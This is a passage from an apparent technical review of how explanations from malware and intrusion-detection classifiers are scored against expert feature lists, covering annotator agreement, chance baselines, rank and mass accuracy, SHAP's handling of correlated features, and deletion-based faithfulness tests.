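| Technical reports | low to obtain, higher to reconcile | behaviors of a sample or family | conflicting names, late or missing coverage |
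| ATT&CK and D3FEND | free, but the mapping takes work | techniques, then features per attack type | inconsistent mapping, or no matching feature |

### AndroTruth: labels from expert reports

In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 8,172 malicious Android apps whose family labels come only from expert reports. They accepted a report if it named a malware family, identified each sample by a hash (a fingerprint of the file), came from a known company or analyst, and had enough technical detail to audit. Scripts found the reports and extracted the obvious facts. People then verified the hashes, family names, dates and behaviors, such as the theft of text messages.

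When several reports covered the same app, the researchers compared the hashes, known aliases, dates and described behavior. The researchers kept the earliest report if the reports were consistent, and dropped the app if they could not resolve a conflict. For example, Kaspersky labeled one sample Youzicheng, while IBM labeled it Cookiethief. The names were not known aliases, and the reports described different behavior. The researchers dropped only four apps for this reason, but many of the apps may have appeared in only one report, so the low number does not show that experts nearly always agree.

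They then tested two popular labeling tools, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, which derive a family name from antivirus engines' results on VirusTotal. Both tools named a family for 7,243 of the apps. For 1,838 of these (25.38%), the tools agreed but contradicted the expert reports, which Bai and colleagues call "misleading consensus". Both tools matched the reports for 55.71%. So when the tools agreed, they contradicted the experts about 31% of the time. Both tools use results from the same engines, so one mistake by the engines can produce two matching wrong labels.

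Some of these conflicts are about names. ClarAVy labeled 145 samples of the banking trojan Godfather as Cerberus, the older trojan that Godfather descends from. Bai and colleagues also trained classifiers on each set of labels. One trained on ClarAVy's labels gave the experts' family name for 60% of the test apps, compared with 97% for the same kind of classifier trained on the experts' labels. The gap was much smaller (0.86 against 0.97) when the researchers ignored the names and scored only how well the classifiers grouped the apps. Bai and colleagues think the reports can be wrong too.

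A family label alone can't serve as a reference for explanations, because it doesn't identify the relevant features. Deriving those features from a broad category is risky. In AndroTruth, 53% of banking trojans request permission to draw over other apps, which can be used to put a fake login screen on top of a real one. A feature list for all banking trojans would probably include this permission, although nearly half of them don't request it.

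### From attack techniques to feature lists

In *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, Alquliti, Karafili and Kang derived feature lists from the ATT&CK and D3FEND frameworks. They matched each type of attack in CICIDS2017, a public dataset of network traffic, to ATT&CK techniques, such as Network Denial of Service for a denial-of-service attack. They then followed the links to D3FEND's detection techniques, consulted ATT&CK's detection advice and real-world examples, and listed the traffic features an analyst should look at. They listed ten features for denial of service but none for bot traffic or infiltration.

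With $E_k$ as the top $k$ features of an explanation and $R$ as the list for that type of attack, their metrics are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E_k \cap R|}{k}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E_k \cap R|}{|R|}$$

and F1, which combines the two. If three of an explanation's top five features are on a list of ten, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.3 and F1 is 0.4.

The researchers applied the metrics to SHAP explanations of three classifiers. Precision for the top five features was 0.30 for a deep neural network, 0.17 for a CNN-BiLSTM (a network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers) and 0.09 for a random forest. The table gives recall, and its last row shows the recall that a random ordering of 76 features would give. UNAD+'s developers kept that number of features from the same dataset.

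| Classifier | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| CNN-BiLSTM | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.82 |
| Random forest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random order | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The neural network's explanations match the lists best when explanations are short, but the CNN-BiLSTM's match better when they are long. With up to 20 features, the random forest's explanations match the lists no better than a random ordering would. The forest may use other evidence, so this does not show that SHAP explained it badly.

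The two attack types with empty lists scored zero recall at every length, although recall is undefined for an empty list (zero divided by zero). Alquliti and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that consistently low scores can mean that the list needs revising. Revising it is only possible if the list is available. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* compares explanations with predefined lists of six to eight features per attack, and finds that the best-matching combination of model and explainer varies by attack. The paper does not give the lists, so a reader can't tell whether the variation comes from the explainers or from the lists.

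Experts also disagree about which technique an attack belongs to. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined detection rules from three commercial security products. They found 37 threats that at least two products had rules for. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the labels matched completely for only one threat. Overall, the products agreed on 37 of 296 labels (12.5%).

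That figure exaggerates the disagreement, since two products may detect different parts of the same attack. Two nearly identical rules are better evidence of it. Both trigger when someone runs nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. Elastic's label implies that the attacker is controlling the machine remotely, while Splunk's implies data theft. Virkud and colleagues find both labels reasonable, but the two would probably lead to different feature lists.

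*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) is a study plan with sensible precautions but no results yet. Two people will independently map malware features to techniques, and the study will report how well they agree. It will also repeat the comparison with a shuffled mapping to estimate the score expected by chance.

### Choosing and questioning the experts

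Li and Gadyatskaya (2024), in *Position*, knew of only one study in which experts evaluated explanations of malware verdicts. That study, by Bhusal and colleagues, had a single participant, an expert with more than ten years of experience. With only one participant, we can't distinguish knowledge that experts share from personal habit.

One person's judgments can also change over time. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 professionals to rate the severity of vulnerabilities with CVSS, an industry-standard scoring system. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Each participant rated four vulnerabilities, so if the 68% includes everyone who changed at least one rating, roughly a quarter of the individual ratings changed. Marking relevant features is a different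 task but calls for similar judgment. Asking some experts twice would show how stable their marks are.

Recruiting more experienced experts may not solve this. Wunder and colleagues found that errors were related more to problematic parts of the scoring system than to the evaluators' experience. In the malware game, experts classified only about 80% of the programs correctly. Clear instructions may therefore help more than strict recruitment. At least two experts should mark the same samples.

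Expert annotation takes a lot of time. In a pilot by Wunder and colleagues, participants took about four minutes to rate each of ten vulnerabilities, and several felt depleted afterwards. At five minutes per file, two experts who each marked 200 files would need 33 hours in total, and marking the features of a malware file probably takes longer than five minutes.

Experts should give their marks before they see the explanation. The expert in Bhusal and colleagues' study found SHAP's selection of the feature "author_dot" interesting, because they had not previously considered it a sign of a malicious PDF. If this expert had written a feature list after the interview, they might have included author_dot, and the match would have counted in SHAP's favor even though the expert got the feature from SHAP. The model's verdict can have a similar effect, since an expert who reads "malicious" will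 look for malicious signs even in a harmless file.

Li and Gadyatskaya point out that people tend to mark a feature as either important or not, while an explainer may give it a score of 0.6, and it is unclear which of the two that score means. Asking experts for three or more levels of relevance would reduce the mismatch.

Experts then have to deal with their disagreements. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged entries independently on a three-point scale and settled their differences by discussion. Bai and colleagues dropped the cases they could not settle. Both methods produce a clean reference but hide which items were controversial. Keeping each expert's original marks as well is better, because an explanation is not clearly wrong if it omits a feature that only one of two experts marked.

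### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of items on which two experts agree can be misleading. When most features are irrelevant, two experts who mark very few will agree on nearly all of them, even if they never mark the same one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each expert marked features at random, at their usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

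Suppose two analysts go through the same 100 features of a file.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 8 | 4 |
| A: not relevant | 6 | 82 |

They agree on 90 features, so $p_o$ is 0.90. Analyst A marks 12% of the features as relevant and analyst B marks 14%, which gives

$$p_e = 0.12 \times 0.14 + 0.88 \times 0.86 \approx 0.774, \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.900 - 0.774}{1 - 0.774} \approx 0.56$$

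So 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.56, and with 100 features the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.30 to 0.82. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking based on recorded incidents. It reports a kappa of 0.20 and treats the 90% interval, from −0.16 to 0.57, as the most important part of the result. The interval includes zero, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

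Kappa also depends on how many features the experts mark. If both analysts had marked half the features and still agreed on 90, kappa would be 0.80. For this reason, *CTI2TTP* (2026), a study of extracting attack techniques from threat reports, also reports F1 between the annotators. In the example, F1 for the marked features is 2 × 8 / (12 + 14), or about 0.62.

Published kappa values vary with the difficulty of the question. In *AiCEF* (2022), two annotators labeled words in incident reports as attacker, attack, victim or irrelevant, and reached a kappa of 0.98. Agreement on ATT&CK techniques is lower. CTI2TTP reports 0.76 before disagreements were resolved. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports* (2026), two annotators labeled sentences independently, measured kappa on a sample, relabeled 981 low-agreement sentences, and resolved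 the remaining conflicts in a meeting. The average kappa was still only 0.68, and 43% of the techniques fell below the study's threshold of 0.7.

An agreement coefficient can also be fairly high when annotators disagree about what to mark. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), one annotator made 22 annotations in a report and the other made 19. By one matching method, they had 11 in common and gave the same label to 8 of those. The study reports a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure related to kappa) of 0.67 and calls this substantial agreement. For a reference that is supposed to list the relevant evidence, the annotations that only one person made matter as much as the shared ones.

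In *AnnoCTR* (2024), one expert marked the whole dataset, and a second annotator marked nine documents as a check. The sets of techniques the two found in each document matched with an average F1 of only 54%. It would be unfair to fault an explainer for matching the first annotator's list only as well as the second annotator did.

### Problems that more experts do not solve

Expert knowledge goes out of date as attackers change their methods. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that ATT&CK includes only repeatedly verified behavior, so it may lack new behavior. Expert reports can also come late. In AndroTruth, 28% of the samples appeared in a public report more than a year after they were first submitted to VirusTotal. A reference should therefore have a date, and a low score on newer samples may mean only that the reference is old.

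Benign verdicts are difficult because analysts usually call a file harmless when nothing in it looks bad, which leaves few positive signs to mark. *Living off the Analyst* notes that analysts' detection rules target malware and provide no new signs of harmlessness. Alquliti and colleagues exclude benign traffic and average their scores only over attacks that the classifier identified correctly. Their scores don't cover false alarms or missed attacks, where a convincing but wrong explanation could do the most damage.

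Experts and models may also use different inputs. An expert reads code or watches behavior, while a classifier receives encoded features such as the fragment "QQSV". The first stage of UNAD+ receives principal components, which are weighted mixtures of traffic features, and no analyst could sensibly mark one as suspicious. Alharbi and Syed plan to give no score to files whose top features have no behavioral meaning, and to report how many features their mapping covers. This is less misleading than giving those files a zero, but the remaining scores describe only the files that are easiest to interpret.

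Another problem is that the comparison is circular when the people who labeled the training data also supply the reference. Suppose analysts labeled a training file as malicious whenever it imported functions for injecting code into other processes. A detector trained on these labels will learn the same rule, a faithful explainer will report it, and the analysts will mark the imports as relevant. The excellent agreement would show only that the detector had learned the analysts' rule, not that the rule was right. The detector could still block debuggers, which are harmless but use such functions too.

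The same can happen when the labels and the reference come from related tools. Alharbi and Syed's training labels come from antivirus results, and their reference comes from capa, a tool that recognizes a program's capabilities. They will report agreement with ClarAVy's tags separately from the main score, because those tags also come from antivirus results. They also state that agreement with any of these tags shows plausibility, not correctness. In the malware game, Aonzo and colleagues avoided this overlap by withholding the VirusTotal data from the models.

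### When authors judge plausibility themselves

Alzubi and Stahl developed *UNAD+* and judged the plausibility of its explanations without an expert reference. They define plausibility as whether an explanation highlights features that are meaningful for the predicted class, and they assessed it by reading LIME explanations of representative cases. They report no expert panel, no list written in advance and no agreement score. For correctly detected attacks in one dataset, LIME highlighted the number of bytes transferred, the connection's status flag and the type of service, which are all relevant to suspicious traffic. But most features in such a dataset describe some meaningful property of a connection, so almost any explanation would probably have passed this test.

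They also found the explanations of wrong verdicts interpretable. They regard this as useful for debugging, and it may be, but it means their plausibility check did not distinguish the classifier's correct verdicts from its wrong ones.

In UNAD+, a domain expert already reviews some of the provisional labels before the second classifier trains on them. An expert who took no part in that review could have listed five expected features for each type of attack before anyone ran LIME. The list would have been a crude reference, but comparing the explanations with it could have revealed a mismatch.

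## Scoring the overlap between explanations and expert knowledge

Once experts have marked the relevant features, a researcher can count how many of those features an explanation ranks near the top, or add up the attribution they receive. These scores are easy to compute but hard to interpret, because a score of 0.6 can mean strong agreement or be about what a random ranking would get, depending on the number of features.

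### Three scores

Top-$k$ overlap is the precision that Alquliti and colleagues used for intrusion detection, i.e. the share of an explanation's top $k$ features that are in the expert reference. Relevance rank accuracy is the same score with $k$ set to the size of the reference, as *Finding the right XAI method* (2023) points out. Relevance mass accuracy ignores the ranking and divides the attribution on the expert features by the total attribution. With $E_k$ as the top $k$ features, $R$ as the reference and $\phi_i$ as the attribution of feature $i$:

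$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|E_{|R|} \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i}{\sum_i \phi_i}$$

The invented analysts marked two of the five features of invoice_viewer.exe: the imports for injecting code and the registry path. SHAP gave these 0.9 and 0.4 out of a total of 6.5, so its mass accuracy is 1.3/6.5, or 0.20. Its top two features are the linker version and the packed code, so its rank accuracy is zero.

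| Score | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Top-4 overlap | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rank accuracy ($k = 2$) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mass accuracy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Nearly all of these scores are below chance, as they should be for a detector that relies mostly on the linker version. The exception is the top-4 overlap of Integrated Gradients, which is 0.50, the highest possible value, because only two of any four features can be on a list of two. Rank accuracy avoids this ceiling, so it is easier to compare across samples with lists of different lengths.

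Rank accuracy and mass accuracy can also disagree. If an explainer assigns 90% of its attribution to one of five expert features and the rest to features outside the list, mass accuracy is 0.9, even though the explanation misses the other four expert features.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) introduced rank accuracy and mass accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They tested explainers on models that answered questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. If the question was what material a small cyan sphere is made of, the reference was the sphere's pixels. Because they had made the background uninformative, they could assume that a model with the right answer had used the objects. They considered such scores unreliable for real photographs, where a classifier may recognize a cow by the grass. Scores based on a list of features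 from security analysts have a similar problem, because a classifier can be accurate without using those features.

### Overlap by chance

Suppose an expert marks $k$ of $d$ features and an explainer ranks the features at random. Each of the explainer's top $k$ features is on the expert's list with probability $k/d$, so the expected rank accuracy is $k/d$. Randomly shuffling the attributions among the features also gives an expected mass accuracy of $k/d$.

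Three matches out of five give a rank accuracy of 0.6. A random ranking scores at least this high half the time when there are ten features in total, but in fewer than 1% of cases when there are 42.

Cohen's kappa can correct for this. If the expert and the explainer each choose $k$ features and $r$ of them match, it simplifies to

$$\kappa = \frac{r/k - k/d}{1 - k/d} = \frac{rd - k^2}{k(d-k)}$$

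*A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021) credits this index to Kuncheva. Researchers mostly use it to check whether a feature-selection method picks the same features on resampled data, as in *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014). If two lists of five features share three, the index is 0.20 when there are ten features in total and 0.55 when there are 42.

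A random ranking is a very weak baseline, though, because an explainer can score well while ignoring the model, as *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) warns. A second baseline should therefore use the data but ignore the model. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) tested explainers on synthetic images with known relevant pixels, and simple edge-detection filters outscored explainers in one scenario. A later method did much better than other explainers on the same benchmark, but in one scenario it was still no better than the filters, according to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025). The filters failed on brain scans whose artificial lesions had no clear edges, so the strength of this baseline depends on the data. Arras and colleagues mention that even a fixed answer, pointing at the center of every photograph, gets a good score on a related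 test.

An obvious model-free baseline for security data ranks the features by how well each one predicts the label in the training set and uses that ranking for every sample. If an explainer doesn't match expert knowledge better than this baseline does, its agreement with experts is no evidence that its explanations reflect anything about the classifier.

### Negative attributions

Arras and colleagues defined mass accuracy for attributions that are zero or positive, and under that condition it lies between 0 and 1. Most explainers used in security also produce negative attributions. Suppose the expert features receive 0.8 in total and the other features −0.7. The formula gives

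$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 - 0.7} = 8$$

which is meaningless as a share. With absolute values, the score is 0.8/1.5, or 0.53. The signed version is also very unstable. If the other features receive −0.79, the score is 80, and if they receive −0.81, it is −80, while the version with absolute values stays at about 0.50. The average of 80 and −80 is zero, so a mean over many samples can look harmless when the individual scores are absurd.

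SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the classifier's score for the sample minus its score for the baseline. An overlap measure that divides by this sum therefore has a small denominator whenever the two scores are close, even if the individual attributions are large.

*A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) converts attributions to nonnegative values before calculating mass accuracy. The method of conversion can change the score a lot. In the example, the score is 0.53 with absolute values and 1 when negative attributions are dropped. If the experts were asked to mark evidence of malice, only attributions towards "malicious" should count, but absolute values make more sense if they were asked to mark everything relevant to the decision.

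The choice can also inflate scores. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of reducing the three color channels to one nonnegative value per pixel, and reported the best score for each explainer. They disclosed this and were using a controlled benchmark. A researcher who did the same with an analyst's list would be picking whichever reduction made each explainer agree most with the list.

Scores based on ranks have a milder version of the problem. If an explainer ranks features by absolute value, a feature that experts regard as evidence of malice counts as a match even when the explainer gives it a large attribution towards "benign". *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), which compares explainers with one another, includes a stricter measure called sign agreement that counts a shared feature only if its direction also matches. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently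 Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports rank accuracy and a second score that evaluates positive and negative evidence. Either approach requires experts to mark direction as well as relevance, which takes little extra time.

### Correlated features

When two features carry the same information, an explainer may divide the credit between them, while experts may have listed only one. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) works out how this happens in SHAP. To calculate Shapley values, SHAP needs values for the features it has not revealed. Interventional SHAP takes them from other files, regardless of the revealed features. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the revealed features.

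On invoice_viewer.exe, packed code adds 2 points to the score, compared with 0.6 for the average file, so its attribution is 1.4. Now add a feature that the detector does not use, high entropy, which means that the file's bytes look random. Suppose that this file has it, and that 90% of high-entropy files are packed. In conditional SHAP, revealing the entropy first raises the expected contribution of packing from 0.6 to 1.8. Revealing it after the packing changes nothing. The average over the two orders is

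$$\phi_{\text{entropy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1.8 - 0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = 0.6$$

and packed code keeps only 0.8. An analyst who listed entropy would see partial agreement on a feature that has no effect on the score. If only 10% of high-entropy files were packed, entropy would get −0.2, although the detector and the file would be the same.

Mohseni and colleagues prove that a feature with $m-1$ exact copies keeps $1/m$ of its attribution. Suppose a detector's explanation gives 3 points to the code-injection imports, which are the only feature on the expert's list, and 2 to the linker version. Rank accuracy is 1 and mass accuracy is 0.6. If the dataset also records the imports under a second name that is not on the list, each copy gets 1.5 points and the linker version ranks first. Rank accuracy falls to 0 and mass accuracy to 0.3.

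To test the prediction, Mohseni and colleagues added copies of features to EMBER-2018, a version of the public malware dataset. With a LightGBM classifier, the originals in 20 pairs of an original and its copy lost 49.5% of their attribution, close to the 50% that the theory predicts. With XGBoost, the mean loss was about 38%, but some groups of features lost more than 80% and others gained. Accuracy did not change.

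The paper describes the detectors as fixed, but it also attributes the erratic results to how XGBoost chooses among identical features when it builds its trees. That can only happen if the model was trained with the copied features present. In that case, the model may have used some of the copies, and part of the shift in the explanations would be faithful to the new model. An agreement score falls whether or not the model used the copies.

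Interventional SHAP gives no credit to unused features, but it mixes features from different files. It can therefore query the classifier on combinations that no real program would have, such as packed code with the byte statistics of an unpacked file.

One remedy is to merge strongly correlated features into narrow groups before anyone ranks or marks them. Another is to give credit for near matches. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compares overlap measures adjusted to give this credit. It calculated them for all 16,384 pairs of subsets of seven features, and the adjusted measures differed strongly from the unadjusted one. The only adjusted measure without a correction for chance also differed strongly from the others, so measures that credit near matches still need a chance baseline.

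### The Tallinn study

*Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification*, by Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, applies rank accuracy and mass accuracy to real alerts from the security operations center of Tallinn University of Technology. An intrusion detection system there triggers about 200,000 alerts a day. Vaarandi and Guerra-Manzanares describe building the dataset in *Stream Clustering Guided Supervised Learning for Classifying NIDS Alerts*. Over 60 days in early 2022, they combined 11.6 million alerts into about 1.4 million groups, each from one detection rule and one external host within a few minutes. They labeled 20,952 groups (1.5%) as important and the rest as irrelevant.

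The center's analysts named five features that determine whether an alert matters:

- SignatureID, the number of the detection rule
- SignatureMatchesPerDay, the average number of alerts the rule triggers per day
- SignatureIDSimilarity, which measures how common the rule has been among comparable recent alert groups
- Similarity, the average of the similarity scores for all of the group's attributes
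- SCAS, which records whether a clustering algorithm considers the group an outlier

Kalakoti and colleagues took 10,000 important and 10,000 irrelevant groups, and trained an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, on 80% of them. It classified about 99.6% of the 4,000 test groups correctly. They explained its output for 2,000 of the test groups with LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and traces the differences back to the features. Its attributions, like SHAP's, add up to the change in the output.

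They do not give a chance level. The dataset has 34 similarity scores for single attributes, and eight other features remain after the ones they excluded, which makes 42. The chance level is therefore 5/42, or 0.12. (Their DeepLIFT example includes an internal IP address, one of the features they say they excluded. With both IP addresses included, chance would be 0.11.)

| Explainer | Rank accuracy | Expert features in top 5 | Corrected for chance | Mass accuracy (standard deviation) | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity |
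|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.68 | 3.4 | 0.63 | 0.78 (25.28) | 0.76 | 78% |
| LIME | 0.53 | 2.6 | 0.46 | 0.62 (9.70) | 0.42 | 60% |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 (3.83) | 0.40 | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 | 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.59 (0.68) | 0.18 | 74% |

The last two columns measure faithfulness. DeepLIFT's explanations also varied least after small changes to the input, and Integrated Gradients' explanations were the most concentrated on a few features.

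All four rank accuracies are well above chance. The mass accuracies are unusable. Their standard deviations all exceed 0.5, which is impossible for a number that always lies between 0 and 1, so negative attributions must have entered the calculation. The formula Kalakoti and colleagues give uses signed values. In their SHAP example the baseline output is 0.025, so for an alert with an output near zero the attributions would sum to almost zero.

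DeepLIFT's mean mass accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 1.9, based on a standard deviation of 25.28 over 2,000 points. Kalakoti and colleagues nevertheless find that DeepLIFT outperforms each of the other methods on mass accuracy, with $p$-values below $10^{-50}$. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is much less sensitive to extreme values than a mean, but it still counts a mass accuracy of 8 as better than a perfect 1.

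The signs of the attributions may also have distorted the rank accuracies, probably by lowering them. The formula sorts features from the highest attribution to the lowest, so a large negative attribution puts a feature at the bottom. In the example of an important alert, DeepLIFT gives SCAS a negative attribution, which Kalakoti and colleagues interpret as evidence of its influence on the verdict. The formula as written would count SCAS as a miss.

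### Does the alignment validate the explainers?

Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods' alignment with the analysts' features "validates their effectiveness in capturing domain expertise". This conclusion is generous for Integrated Gradients, which found fewer than two of the five features on average. For the other methods, whether it holds depends on what else could have produced the scores.

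All four explainers described the same LSTM, so the differences between their scores come from the explainers, which supports the conclusion. The explainers rank in the same order on rank accuracy and on faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the attributions match the change in output when features are set to baseline values. We would expect this if the LSTM uses the analysts' features and the more faithful explainers report them more often. But two orderings of four explainers match by chance one time in 24, and monotonicity gives a different order, with DeepLIFT still first but the other three reversed.

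The LSTM very probably uses features on the list. In the full dataset, the clustering algorithm flagged 99.1% of the important groups as outliers and only 3.8% of the irrelevant ones. On a balanced random sample, a rule that used only this flag, the SCAS feature, would be right about 98% of the time. The LSTM, which is 99.6% accurate, could get the same information from correlated features, but it would be odd if it used none of the listed ones.

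An explainer could match the analysts' list without explaining the LSTM. Vaarandi and Guerra-Manzanares had trained 45 random forests on these alerts, and all of them had the same three most important features, which are all on the list: SignatureMatchesPerDay, SignatureIDSimilarity and Similarity. An explainer that printed these three for every alert, followed by any two other features, would have a rank accuracy of at least 0.6 without running the LSTM. That is better than LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. With SCAS as the fourth feature, it would reach at least 0.8 and beat DeepLIFT as well. So we can use the rank accuracies to rule out random explanations, but not to tell an explanation of this LSTM from general knowledge about the dataset. DeepLIFT's faithfulness correlation of 0.76 is better evidence that it describes the LSTM.

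Integrated Gradients' low score is also ambiguous. The method could be unfaithful, or it could be assigning importance to features outside the list that correlate with those on it. SHAP's overall ranking for the LSTM may include such a feature. The most influential features in that ranking are three from the list and ProtoSimilarity, which measures how common the alert's network protocol has been. Alerts from one rule will usually share a protocol, so ProtoSimilarity probably overlaps a good deal with SignatureIDSimilarity. The listed features also overlap with one another. Similarity is an average that includes SignatureIDSimilarity, and several of the five measure roughly how routine an alert is.

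The comparison may also be partly circular, because the labels and the list may share a source. Vaarandi and Guerra-Manzanares labeled the alerts themselves. Vaarandi also developed the clustering algorithm behind the SCAS feature and co-authored the study by Kalakoti and colleagues. The list comes from analysts at the same center, which had used the customized algorithm in production since 2021. Kalakoti and colleagues do not report whether any of the analysts helped with the labels or knew which features the random forests had relied on. If any did, the list would partly describe what works on this dataset. Even if none did, the labels and the list reflect one center's idea of an important alert.

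The tiny $p$-values come from 2,000 alerts but only one LSTM and one list of five features, so they don't show whether the explainers would rank in the same order with another model or list. Analysts at a second center could name different features, which might change the order.

### What to report with an agreement score

The most important numbers to report are the total number of features, the size of the expert list and $k$, because readers need all three to work out the chance level. Reporting scores at several values of $k$ also helps, because the best one varies. In the study by Alquliti and colleagues, the neural network's F1 for denial-of-service attacks peaked at $k = 15$, although the expert list had only ten features. A researcher who reports a single $k$ should choose it before seeing the scores.

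A report should also state:

- the score of a random ranking and of a ranking that ignores the model
- whether the score uses signed, absolute or only positive attributions, and which output of the model they refer to
- the median and the spread over samples, because a few extreme values can dominate a mean (Alquliti and colleagues suggest medians or trimmed averages for the same reason)
- which features are strongly correlated, and whether a near match counts
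- which samples are included, with separate scores for each verdict and for the classifier's mistakes
- who wrote the list, when, and whether they had any part in labeling the data
- how many models and explainers the researcher tried, including those left out of the results

The main result for DeepLIFT in the Tallinn study could then read: "On average, 3.4 of the analysts' five features were among DeepLIFT's top five of 42 features. The top five of a random ranking would include 0.6 of them on average, and a fixed list based on earlier random forests would include at least three."

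## Testing faithfulness without expert opinion

Agreement scores don't measure whether an explanation matches the classifier's behavior, which is why a fixed list could have outscored all four explainers in the Tallinn study. Faithfulness tests check this without an analyst, by changing the input or the classifier and comparing the result with the explanation.

### The deletion test

A deletion test removes the features at the top of an explanation and measures how far the classifier's score falls. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, call the score that remains the descriptive accuracy. Number the features of file $x$ by their rank in the explanation, and let $c$ be the original verdict. The descriptive accuracy after $k$ deletions is then

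$$DA_k(x) = f_c(x \mid x_1 = 0, \ldots, x_k = 0)$$

Plotting this for increasing $k$ gives a deletion curve. A steep fall suggests that the explainer found features the verdict depended on, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-f})$, converts the invented detector's score of 3.5 into a 97% probability that invoice_viewer.exe is malicious. The table shows how this probability changes as one feature after another is set to zero.

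| Order of deletion | 0 deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 97% | 38% | 8% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 25% |
| Analysts' two features first | 97% | 92% | 88% | 50% | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| Random order, on average | 97% | 81% | 58% | 35% | 14% | 2% | 48% |

The second row shows the "explainer" that prints the analysts' list, followed here by packed code, the linker version and the signature. It has a perfect agreement score but does worse than a random order in the deletion test.

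SHAP's curve is flat at the fourth step because SHAP ranks the missing signature fourth, and deleting an absent feature changes nothing. Integrated Gradients ranks the signature last and does slightly better (24.8% against 25.0%). SHAP's ranking is not a mistake, but the test favors Integrated Gradients because setting features to zero compares the file with an all-zero file, which is the baseline of Integrated Gradients but not of SHAP.

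Benign verdicts are a bigger problem because deleting features from a harmless, unsigned file only raises the toy detector's confidence that it is harmless. The curve never falls, even when the explanation is good.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and faithfulness correlation

Two related measures evaluate a set of features $R$ that an explanation selects. With $s$ as the model's score for its original verdict, $x^{\setminus R}$ as the input without those features and $x^{R}$ as the input with nothing else,

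$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

High comprehensiveness means the model's prediction depended on the selected features, and low sufficiency means those features were enough on their own to produce it. For the linker version and packed code, comprehensiveness is 0.89 and sufficiency is 0.09, which are both good. For the analysts' two features, comprehensiveness is 0.09 and sufficiency is 0.89.

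The two measures can also conflict. Suppose a detector raises an alarm if a file has either of two suspicious imports, and this file has both. An explanation that names only one has perfect sufficiency, because that import alone triggers the alarm, but zero comprehensiveness, because the other still triggers it when the named one is deleted. If the detector requires both imports, naming only one gives high comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency. The explanation is incomplete in both cases, but only comprehensiveness shows this in the first and only sufficiency in the second.

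Both measures ignore the size of the attributions. Faithfulness correlation, which the Tallinn study used, takes it into account. It deletes many random subsets $S$ of a fixed size and correlates the fall in the score with the total attribution of the deleted features:

$$\text{Corr}_S\Bigl(s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S}),\ \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr)$$

On the invented file, deleting each feature on its own lowers the raw score by 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Integrated Gradients assigns exactly these values, so its correlation with them is 1. The correlation for SHAP is 0.96, again because it uses a different baseline. For the analysts' list, with 1 for a marked feature and 0 for the others, it is −0.43.

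### Scrambling the model

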